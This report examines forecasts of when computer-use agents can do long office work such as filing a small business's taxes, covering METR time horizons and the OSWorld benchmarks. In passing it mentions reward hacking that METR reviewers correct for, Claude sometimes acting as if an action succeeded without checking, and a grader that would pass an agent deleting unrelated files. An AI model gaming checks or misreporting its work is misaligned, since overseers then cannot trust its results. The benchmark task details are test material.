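# Forecasting computer-use agents: from short benchmark tasks to complete professional work

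## The tax-filing forecast and the terms it needs

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. It often also runs code and handles files. Several companies already sell such agents. Forecasters disagree about when one will be able to take over office work that lasts for days, and much of the disagreement is about how far progress on short computer tasks carries over to long ones. A June 2025 forecast about one small business's taxes describes one such long task in unusually exact terms.

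The forecast comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) listed the years on which he would take an even bet for various AI milestones. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) For 2028, the milestone was an AI that does his business's taxes from start to finish "as well as a competent general manager could in a week". The steps he named were chasing down receipts on different websites, finding the missing pieces, emailing back and forth with people for invoices, filling out the form, and sending it to the IRS, the US tax agency.

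The standard is a general manager, meaning a careful person who knows the business, not a tax accountant. The week is more ambiguous, since it could mean about forty hours of work or a calendar week spent mostly waiting for replies. Patel expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 but did not count them, because his bet concerns an agent that handles the whole project. He reached the date partly by analogy with language models. Computer use in mid-2025 seemed to him to be at the stage of GPT-2, doing small-business taxes would be the equivalent of GPT-4, and OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He placed a separate even bet on 2032 for AI that learns on the job as readily as a person, meaning that it gets lastingly better at a particular job from experience and feedback. Since 2032 is four years after his date for the taxes, he presumably thinks an agent could do them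 without this ability.

Patel was answering two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sholto Douglas worked on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, and Trenton Bricken studied the inner workings of models. In Patel's retelling, they expected that by the end of 2026 a person could tell an AI to do their taxes. The AI would search email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to people for invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask for approval on edge cases and submit Form 1040, the US individual income tax return. Patel thought this was too early, citing slow feedback on long tasks, scarce training data and the time that new training methods take to mature.

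What the two men said in the interview was more hedged. The transcript of Patel's conversation with them, from May 2025, shows him pressing for dates on one job after another, with Douglas giving most of the answers:

| Job | By when | Douglas's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three successive effects in Photoshop, on a photo the agent must pick out | May 2026 | "Totally" |
| Booking flights | May 2026 | Yes |
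| Patel's taxes, without supervision | May 2026 | Not "with a high degree of trust"; it would click through the tax program TurboTax but might well miss something |
| Receipts for company expense reports | End of 2026 | "Absolutely" |
| The whole tax job, inbox included | End of 2026 | "if someone cares about it" |
| Telling the user which items it is unsure about | End of 2026 | Yes, though "somewhat tricky" to do all the time |

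Patel had asked about taxes when Douglas gave the answer about receipts. The forecast for the whole tax job was conditional on somebody at an AI company spending some training effort on reading the tax code correctly. Earlier in the exchange, Douglas had guessed that one person-month of work would solve this kind of problem. Bricken also thought it "actually not that hard", but noted that an agent would need a memory system and access to all of Patel's accounts. Douglas asked how many of America's tax returns Patel would himself get wrong, and Patel replied that he only wanted the AI to succeed on the median one. The unconditional yes for the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away, therefore covers expense receipts, and Patel's retelling leaves out the condition on the complete tax job.

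### How a computer-use agent works

An agent, as Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, define it, is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, updates its internal state and selects an action towards a goal. They write one turn of this loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ (often a screenshot), $m_t$ is what it has kept in memory, and $a_t$ is its next action. $\pi$ is the rule, in practice a large AI model, that chooses the action based on the goal, observation and memory. The wavy sign means the model draws its action from a range of possible ones, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

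Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude, describes a program, usually called a harness, that operates the computer on the model's behalf. In the tax job, the harness would send the model the task, and the model would typically begin by requesting a screenshot, which the harness would capture and return. The model then selects from a list of 17 actions, such as left-clicking at a point 640 pixels across and 60 down, typing text, or pausing while a page loads. The harness carries out the action and returns the result, and the model selects again. The model can also request several actions at once, such as clicking a search box, typing the search words and taking a new screenshot. The run stops when the model replies without requesting an action, or when the run reaches a limit on the number of rounds. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes nearly the same cycle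 for developers to build.

In this design, the model decides when the work is done. Unless a developer adds a check, nothing in the loop compares the finished tax return with the receipts. Single steps can also go wrong unnoticed. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes acts as if an action succeeded without checking the result, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and confirm the outcome before continuing.

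Some agents type commands into a text window instead of working through the screen. They follow the same loop, according to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), but get different feedback. A command returns a code that shows whether it succeeded, while a screenshot needs interpreting. But commands tend to have larger consequences and are harder to undo. Developers often give one agent both kinds of access, and Anthropic's introductory example adds a command line and a text editor to the mouse and keyboard.

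### Short tasks and complete workflows

Most of what researchers know about these agents comes from benchmarks, which test different models on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of computer-use agents, defines a task as $x_i = (E_i, s_i^0, p_i, V_i)$: an environment such as a desktop with its programs, the state it starts in, a written instruction, and a function that verifies the result. Tasks in OSWorld, one of the best-known benchmarks in this area, have the same structure. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld* page, agents work in real operating systems with desktop and web applications, and automatic checks examine the machine's final state.

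A short task takes a skilled person minutes, and its instruction contains all the information needed to do it. One example is "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop", the sample request in Anthropic's documentation. The median task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes.

A complete workflow starts from a general request and ends with a finished result, and the worker must find missing information and check the outcome. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 such tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the original OSWORLD. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a PDF guide, operate an old reimbursement portal, extract the right amount from messy receipts, and trace the purchases through an email account and a bank account. It must also find the employee's details in an earlier report,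 because the instruction doesn't include them. While the agent works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask before it submits.

This is close to a small version of Patel's tax job. It also shows that length alone does not make a task a workflow. Saving 48 cat pictures one after another would take a person about as long as the median task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, but the benchmark excludes repetition and strings of unrelated subtasks because its difficulty is meant to come from steps that depend on one another. The steps in a tax return do. If an agent files a hotel bill under private spending on Monday, its total will be wrong on Friday, however well it fills in the form. Patel's job is also much longer than the benchmark tasks. If his week means forty hours of work, it is 25 times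 as long as the median workflow in the new benchmark and 1,200 times as long as the median task in the old one.

The choice of score starts to matter with longer tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page distinguishes full completion, the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint (about 27 per task), from the partial score, the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that prepared Patel's return perfectly except for one missing invoice would earn a high partial score but a zero for full completion.

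### Transformative AI

Forecasts about office agents attract attention largely because such agents might lead to a larger change, usually called transformative AI. The term in this sense goes back to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

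That leaves much to judgment, so he added more concrete tests, any one of which would suffice. One is AI that can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages. Another is AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. A third is AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition directly. An AI could therefore qualify without being able to do everything a person can.

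The scale of change meant by "transformative AI" is easy to underestimate. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. In his chart of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death or the two world wars.

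Economists have since proposed a numerical threshold for transformative AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) requires productivity growth of at least three to five times its historical rate. The measure is total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and equipment do not explain. An AI that files one podcast's taxes is a long way from any of these thresholds. Because AI systems did not learn on the job, Patel doubted that transformative AI would come within a few years.

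### From a test score to a date

Forecasters often move quickly through the several steps between benchmark results and dates. One comment under Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site goes from programming to tax work, and from task length to a date, in a few lines. The commenter, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, wrote that the tax milestone "roughly corresponds" to a superhuman coder, an AI that outdoes the best human programmers. He expected that around early 2028. He added that the taxes might need month-long time horizons instead of week-long ones, but that at the growth he was seeing and expecting, this would add less than a year. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, normally 50%.

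Spelled out, the chain has six links:

1. Short-task score: an agent that scores well on short tasks can operate a computer. This could fail to say much about real work if the test instructions supply what a worker would normally have to find out.
2. Task length: researchers order tasks by the time a skilled person needs and see how far up the scale a model gets. Human time may be a poor guide to what is hard for a machine, and *OSWORLD 2.0* includes tasks that people find easy and agents do not.
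3. Reliability: a model that completes a long task half the time will soon complete it nearly always. Small chances of error at each step may instead add up, so that long jobs rarely come out entirely right.
4. Transfer from software to office work: Douglas told Patel that he saw nothing "fundamentally different" about computer use. Programmers can often test code within seconds, though, and an agent trained on such quick feedback may do worse where a mistake surfaces months later.
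5. Whole jobs: once agents can do the tasks that make up a job, they can do the job. They may still fall short if it also takes access to accounts, cooperation from other people, or lessons from last year's mistakes.
6. Date: the forecaster projects the growth of time horizons forward until they reach the length of the job. The answer will be wrong if growth speeds up or slows down, or if the job needs a longer horizon than the forecaster assumed.

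The fourth link matters more as AI improves faster at software than at other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software engineering tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. That forecast doesn't cover work such as collecting a small firm's invoices.

Dates at the end of the chain can also change a lot within a few months. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster at the AI evaluator METR wrote that predictions about software engineering from 14 January 2026 felt "much too conservative" a month later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the group's forecasters moved a median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The milestone was an AI so useful for programming that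 an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

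## Measuring task difficulty by human working time

To rank tasks by difficulty, forecasters need a unit that suits both a two-minute file search and a two-day programming project. The evaluator METR uses the time a skilled person takes to complete each task. It introduced the method in March 2025, and many forecasts of AI progress now start from its charts of time horizons.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less information and often write a program in one go. A model with a two-hour horizon might take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

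### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The set it introduced in January 2026 contains 228, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from about one second to more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. As in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the parts of a long task must also depend on one another, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

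METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, someone estimates one.

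Each model next attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, inside a harness and within a time limit. Every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model passes without doing the task as intended, and correct the scores where they find it.

The last step is to fit a curve to all these passes and failures. Alexander Barry set out the formula in a March 2026 note for METR. It can be written as

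$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. METR finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. The 50% time horizon is $h$, because $p$ equals one half when $t = h$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from ten to twenty. METR also gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones, so that twenty versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

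The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80% success, the part in brackets is one quarter.

Suppose an invented model attempts twelve tasks, three at each of four lengths, and gets six attempts at each task:

| Human time | Passes out of 18 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 33% |
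| 16 hours | 2 | 11% |

A curve with $h$ = 2 hours and $\beta$ = 1 goes exactly through all four points. The 50% time horizon is therefore two hours, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or 30 minutes. The model never attempted a task of either length, so both numbers come from the curve. Another model with the same 50% horizon but a shallower slope, $\beta$ = 0.5, would have an 80% horizon of only seven and a half minutes.

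The gap is large for real models too. By Barry's figures, Claude Opus 4.6, the top performer in METR's measurements in March 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

An agent can succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will do on one particular job, and trying again may not help.

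### From seven months to 3.6 months

In its original measurements, in March 2025, METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, had a horizon of just under an hour.

The models soon began to run out of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, in January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models. The new doubling times depended heavily on where the trend started:

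| Trend measured from | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with the earliest models on the original tasks |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 89 days means growth of about 17 times a year, compared with less than four times for the trend from 2019. Both the old and new sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, so the change of tasks cannot be the whole explanation. But the change did make the trend steeper, because it lowered the starting points and raised the end points. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed.

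*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year (equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months), up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power and that share could no longer grow as fast.

METR's latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. It reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days, though some news coverage, such as *AI Can Now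 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), described the new horizons as about a working week.

Joining the 27 hours to the earlier results in one trend line would be a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February, on the January tasks. If that had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 68 hours by November. The 27 hours may be lower because the new tasks are harder for AI than older tasks that take people equally long, or because the 12-hour estimate was too high. Growth this year may also have been slower than the 3.6 months implies, although that figure presumably comes from comparing models on the same tasks.

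The same problem makes old forecasts hard to score. In January, the METR forecaster at Planned Obsolescence made predictions that she soon found too conservative, including a median guess of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026. The November figure is only slightly higher, but her forecast was for a different set of tasks.

### Too few long tasks

A horizon estimate depends most on tasks that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. As models improve, a fixed set contains fewer such tasks. An April 2026 critique, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, shows that most of the benchmark's 228 tasks add little to the estimate for a strong model. Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 98% on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and 94% on tasks between about 16 minutes and an hour. Its horizon therefore depended mainly on the few dozen longest tasks, none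 of which took more than 30 hours.

The resulting uncertainty is very large. Planned Obsolescence gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, a span of more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the November pace. METR estimates such intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the January tasks.

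In reply to the April critique, a METR researcher accepted that the January task set could not measure Opus 4.6 accurately, but he disputed that overlapping intervals mean METR cannot tell models apart. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which are the same for every model. If the long tasks are unusually easy, every strong model's horizon will be too high, but the better model will usually still rank higher. This seems right, and it means METR's rankings are more reliable than its estimates in hours.

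The critique had also claimed that METR's harness held models back. Its writers withdrew that claim after learning that METR had tested the coding products Claude Code and Codex and found no significant difference.

More long tasks would help, but they are hard to make. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled labour, not counting the work of designing the tasks. METR and Epoch AI tried another approach with a set of programming tasks called MirrorCode. In one task, Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, which Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks. According to the METR researcher, models seem to have partly saturated the test while its designers were still building it, and its tasks were less representative than those in the existing set.

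### How long do the tasks really take?

METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and used estimates for the other 26. The November tasks have the same weakness, since most of their human times are also estimates, according to Faisal.

Barry tried to measure the errors by comparing people who had done the same task, and by comparing estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. A task that METR lists at 16 hours could easily be a four-hour task. These errors don't cancel out at the top of the scale, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated. A strong model that passes them gets too much credit.

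To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested that the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 should be 25 to 40% lower, though he warned against relying on the exact numbers. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

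Another correction goes the other way. METR's averages include only the people who finished, so a task that most people fail can look as short as one that everybody completes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for the failed attempts and got horizons 28 to 47% higher. The two corrections are similar in size, and their combined effect is unclear.

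Errors in the human time estimates affect the doubling time much less than they affect the horizons. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but none of the variations tested changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. At the November pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

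This protection fails if the errors grow with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks are harder than their times suggest, and recent models have improved faster than the trend shows. Recent progress would instead look too fast if the times for long tasks are overestimated, which is Barry's concern.

### The choice of curve

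The formula also assumes that success falls with task length in a particular way, which produces some odd results. When Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but models sometimes fail them. A few such failures make the whole curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing them makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon. The horizon of a model at the edge of what METR can measure therefore depends partly on its failures on tasks that take a few minutes.

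Barry fitted about a dozen kinds of curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and a factor of two in the 80% horizon. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon, which would make recent models somewhat less capable on the longest tasks but more reliable on shorter ones. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation contained an error, an extra term that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it had a similar effect, cutting recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raising their 80% horizons.

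Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question METR's use of the logarithm of human time to measure difficulty. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI changes with human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Above and below that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

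In METR's January estimates, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Most of the growth between them was in the range where the horizon is easier to extend, which may explain some of the steepness of trends that start in 2023 or 2024. Progress since early 2025 has been in a range where the logarithm of working time tracks difficulty better.

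### The choice of tasks

Barry ranked task selection first among these sources of uncertainty. It often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Opus 4.6 is again the clearest case. About 15% of METR's January tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised these problems. He suspected that Opus 4.6 was simply good at optimisation problems, and that there were enough of them to affect its horizon.

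The confidence intervals account for this kind of chance in which tasks were sampled, but only among tasks like those METR already has, not for how such tasks differ from ordinary work. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, including computer use, but with horizons at different levels. A 27-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't show that an agent can do bookkeeping that takes a person 27 hours.

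METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. A program can score them, they seldom involve other people, and the instructions include everything important. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and their success fell substantially when METR judged their work as a whole and not only by automatic tests. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark.

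AI companies' internal figures show a similar pattern. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with the companies' own data on real research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which inferred METR horizons from models' scores on a different index.

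A task's working time also depends on how well the person doing it knows the job. METR's professionals come to each task fresh, like a new employee or a freelancer, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what somebody who knows the job does in eight hours. Patel's tax forecast instead uses the time of a general manager who already knows the business. A newcomer would first have to learn which accounts exist, who sends invoices late and what last year's return looked like. If the taxes take the manager forty hours, they could take a newcomer sixty or eighty, and METR's scale would use the newcomer's time.

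## Short computer-use tests and what a high score shows

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent can use desktop office programs. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests that skill more directly, with 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux. The agents work in real programs, including Chrome, the Thunderbird email program, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. About three quarters of the tasks need only one program, and the median task took people 112 seconds. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent takes roughly 30 actions per task.

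Xie and colleagues illustrate the test with a small bookkeeping task. The user asks the agent to update a spreadsheet with the past few days' transactions, using the receipts in a folder. Before the agent starts, a script downloads the spreadsheet and images of the receipts to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset after each run, and opens the spreadsheet. The agent must open and read each receipt, work out how the sheet is organised, type in the new entries and save the file. When it declares the task done, another script copies the spreadsheet out of the virtual machine and compares it with the researchers' finished version, allowing approximate matches in some cells.

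The script checks only the finished spreadsheet, so an agent that deleted an unrelated file along the way would still pass. The task also starts with the receipts already collected in one folder, whereas collecting them is much of the work in Patel's tax job.

About 8% of the tasks are impossible on purpose, usually because the user asks for a feature that the program lacks. An agent passes these by declaring that the task can't be done.

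### From 12% to 86%

At launch, the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. On tasks that involved several programs, the best agent completed less than 7%.

By mid-2025 OSWorld needed repairs. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from XLANG Lab, which maintains the test, describes how about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had begun to block automated visitors, and one had removed the export button that a task relied on. Scoring scripts had also rejected correct solutions that the designers hadn't thought of, such as a different spreadsheet formula with the same result. The team mostly corrected the scripts and left the instructions unchanged where it could.

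The later scores below are for the corrected version. They come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, and cover models working through the screen without extra coding tools.

| Date | Model | Limit on steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model at launch (original version) | 15 | 12.2% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
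| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

Systems that add coding tools and other software around a model can score higher. The best such system in Yutori's copy, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, reached 90.2% in July 2026.

Part of the rise since 2024 comes from letting agents work for longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 62.9% with a limit of 100. But even at 15 steps it scored more than three times as high as the best model when the test launched, so most of the improvement is probably real. Small differences near the top are less meaningful. Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 points, but each model took the test only once, and the scores of a smaller model that took it twice had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

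Several AI companies now report above-human scores on the corrected version, according to *cua-speedrun*. The human score is 72%, from the original study, in which people attempted the uncorrected tasks. The participants were college students, some of whom probably had to learn programs such as GIMP as they went. Experienced users would presumably do better on the corrected tasks, but the leaderboard doesn't include a score for them.

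### What OSWorld's tasks require

Epoch AI reviewed every task in the corrected version and found that most are simple parts of a larger activity, such as adding page numbers to a document. It cites an analysis showing that the median task needs only six clicks, text entries or keyboard commands. An example is filling the background of an image with green while leaving the object in front unchanged. Only 5% of tasks need more than 50 actions. In one of these, which needs 104, the agent must mark multiple-choice exams and enter the scores in a spreadsheet.

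Agents take about 30 actions on a task that needs six, which suggests that they spend much of their time looking, waiting and correcting mistakes. However, actions may be counted differently in the two figures.

An agent can also earn a high score on OSWorld partly by programming instead of using the mouse. Epoch AI found that an agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely by typing commands. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. One task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can write a few lines of code that edit the file. A customer who only wants the spreadsheet filled in has little reason to care which method the agent uses. The method matters to a forecaster, though, because an agent might improve its OSWorld score by getting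 better at programming and still struggle with an online portal that it can only use by clicking.

In many tasks, the hardest part was working out what the instruction meant. One task asks the agent to align a textbox on each of three slides to the right, centre or left, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether a careful reader could tell which was meant. Office workers also get vague instructions, but they can ask for clarification, while an OSWorld agent has to guess which reading the scoring script accepts.

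About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the stored answer to a calculation was wrong. In another, the user asked to zoom out "a little bit", and the grading script accepted any reduction, even to an unusable 10%. About another 10% depend on live websites, which can change at any time.

With that many faulty tasks, scores between 86% and 90% are close to the highest an honest agent could get, so OSWorld can no longer distinguish well between the strongest agents. The ceiling isn't exactly 90%, because some of the faulty tasks are too easy to pass.

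### When the scoring is wrong

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues examined how often the scoring scripts fail agents that deserved to pass. They collected 150 recorded failures from five computer-use benchmarks, including 57 from OSWorld. Two AI models reviewed the full record of each attempt, including screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the AI models disagreed.

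The scripts had wrongly recorded 15.3% of these attempts as failures. In 16 cases, the agent had completed the task but the script rejected the result. In another seven, the task was impossible as set. One OSWorld task, for example, involved the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The rate for OSWorld alone was similar, at 17.5% (ten of 57). These percentages are rough because the samples are small and the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, one reviewer judged 7.7% of the scripts' verdicts wrong and another 20.2%.

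This changes a high score only slightly. Of the 57 OSWorld failures, eight (14%) were really successes. If the same were true of Claude Fable 5's failures, its score would rise from 86% to about 88%. The share may well be higher for the strongest models, because they have fewer real failures while the faulty tasks stay the same. But Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures. Nobody knows how many recorded successes were wrong, and a script that accepts any amount of zooming out will produce some false successes.

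Of the 122 real failures in the audit, 39% involved poor checking or a failure to respond to what was on the screen, 35% came from bad planning, and only 14% were errors in carrying out a reasonable plan, such as clicking the wrong button. The most common single problem was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

### Similar scores on short tasks, different results on longer ones

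Because OSWorld's scripts check the end result, an agent that fails at the last step usually gets the same zero as one that fails at the first. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps in between. Its 305 tasks each contain about nine subgoals, which the agent must complete in order. The average task uses 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some tasks run on unusual versions of Linux.

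Annotators marked which subgoal each step of the recorded agent runs aimed at and whether it succeeded. Wang and colleagues used these labels to test AI judges, then had the best judge score all the models. That judge agreed with the annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for independent human reviewers. The results below leave out subgoals that the annotators considered impossible.

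| Model | Tasks with every subgoal completed | Subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed more of the subgoals than either Claude model but finished slightly fewer tasks. A task fails if even one subgoal is missed, so the Claude models' misses seem to be concentrated in fewer tasks. A business owner who wants a finished return would prefer the Claude models' pattern, but someone who plans to check and complete the work might prefer Sol's.

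Two agents with similar scores on short tasks can score very differently on longer, less familiar ones. MiniMax M3, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored 75.2% on OSWorld, eight points behind Claude Opus 5, but was 47 points behind on *OSWorld-Pro*. It often missed the spot it was trying to click, and it completed only about 10% of the tasks on the unusual versions of Linux. Wang and colleagues suggest that models get little practice with such systems in training.

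For the best models the fall is much smaller, from 83.4% to 75.7% for Opus 5. Some of this fall could come from errors by the AI judge. It misjudges about 6% of subgoals, which can affect many tasks when each has nine subgoals.

Opus 5 completed one task despite spending 59 steps on irrelevant actions. It spent an average of 9.5 steps on an impossible subgoal before giving up, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent almost 40. An agent doing Patel's taxes would also have to decide when to stop looking whenever a website no longer had the invoice it needed.

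### Office work in a browser

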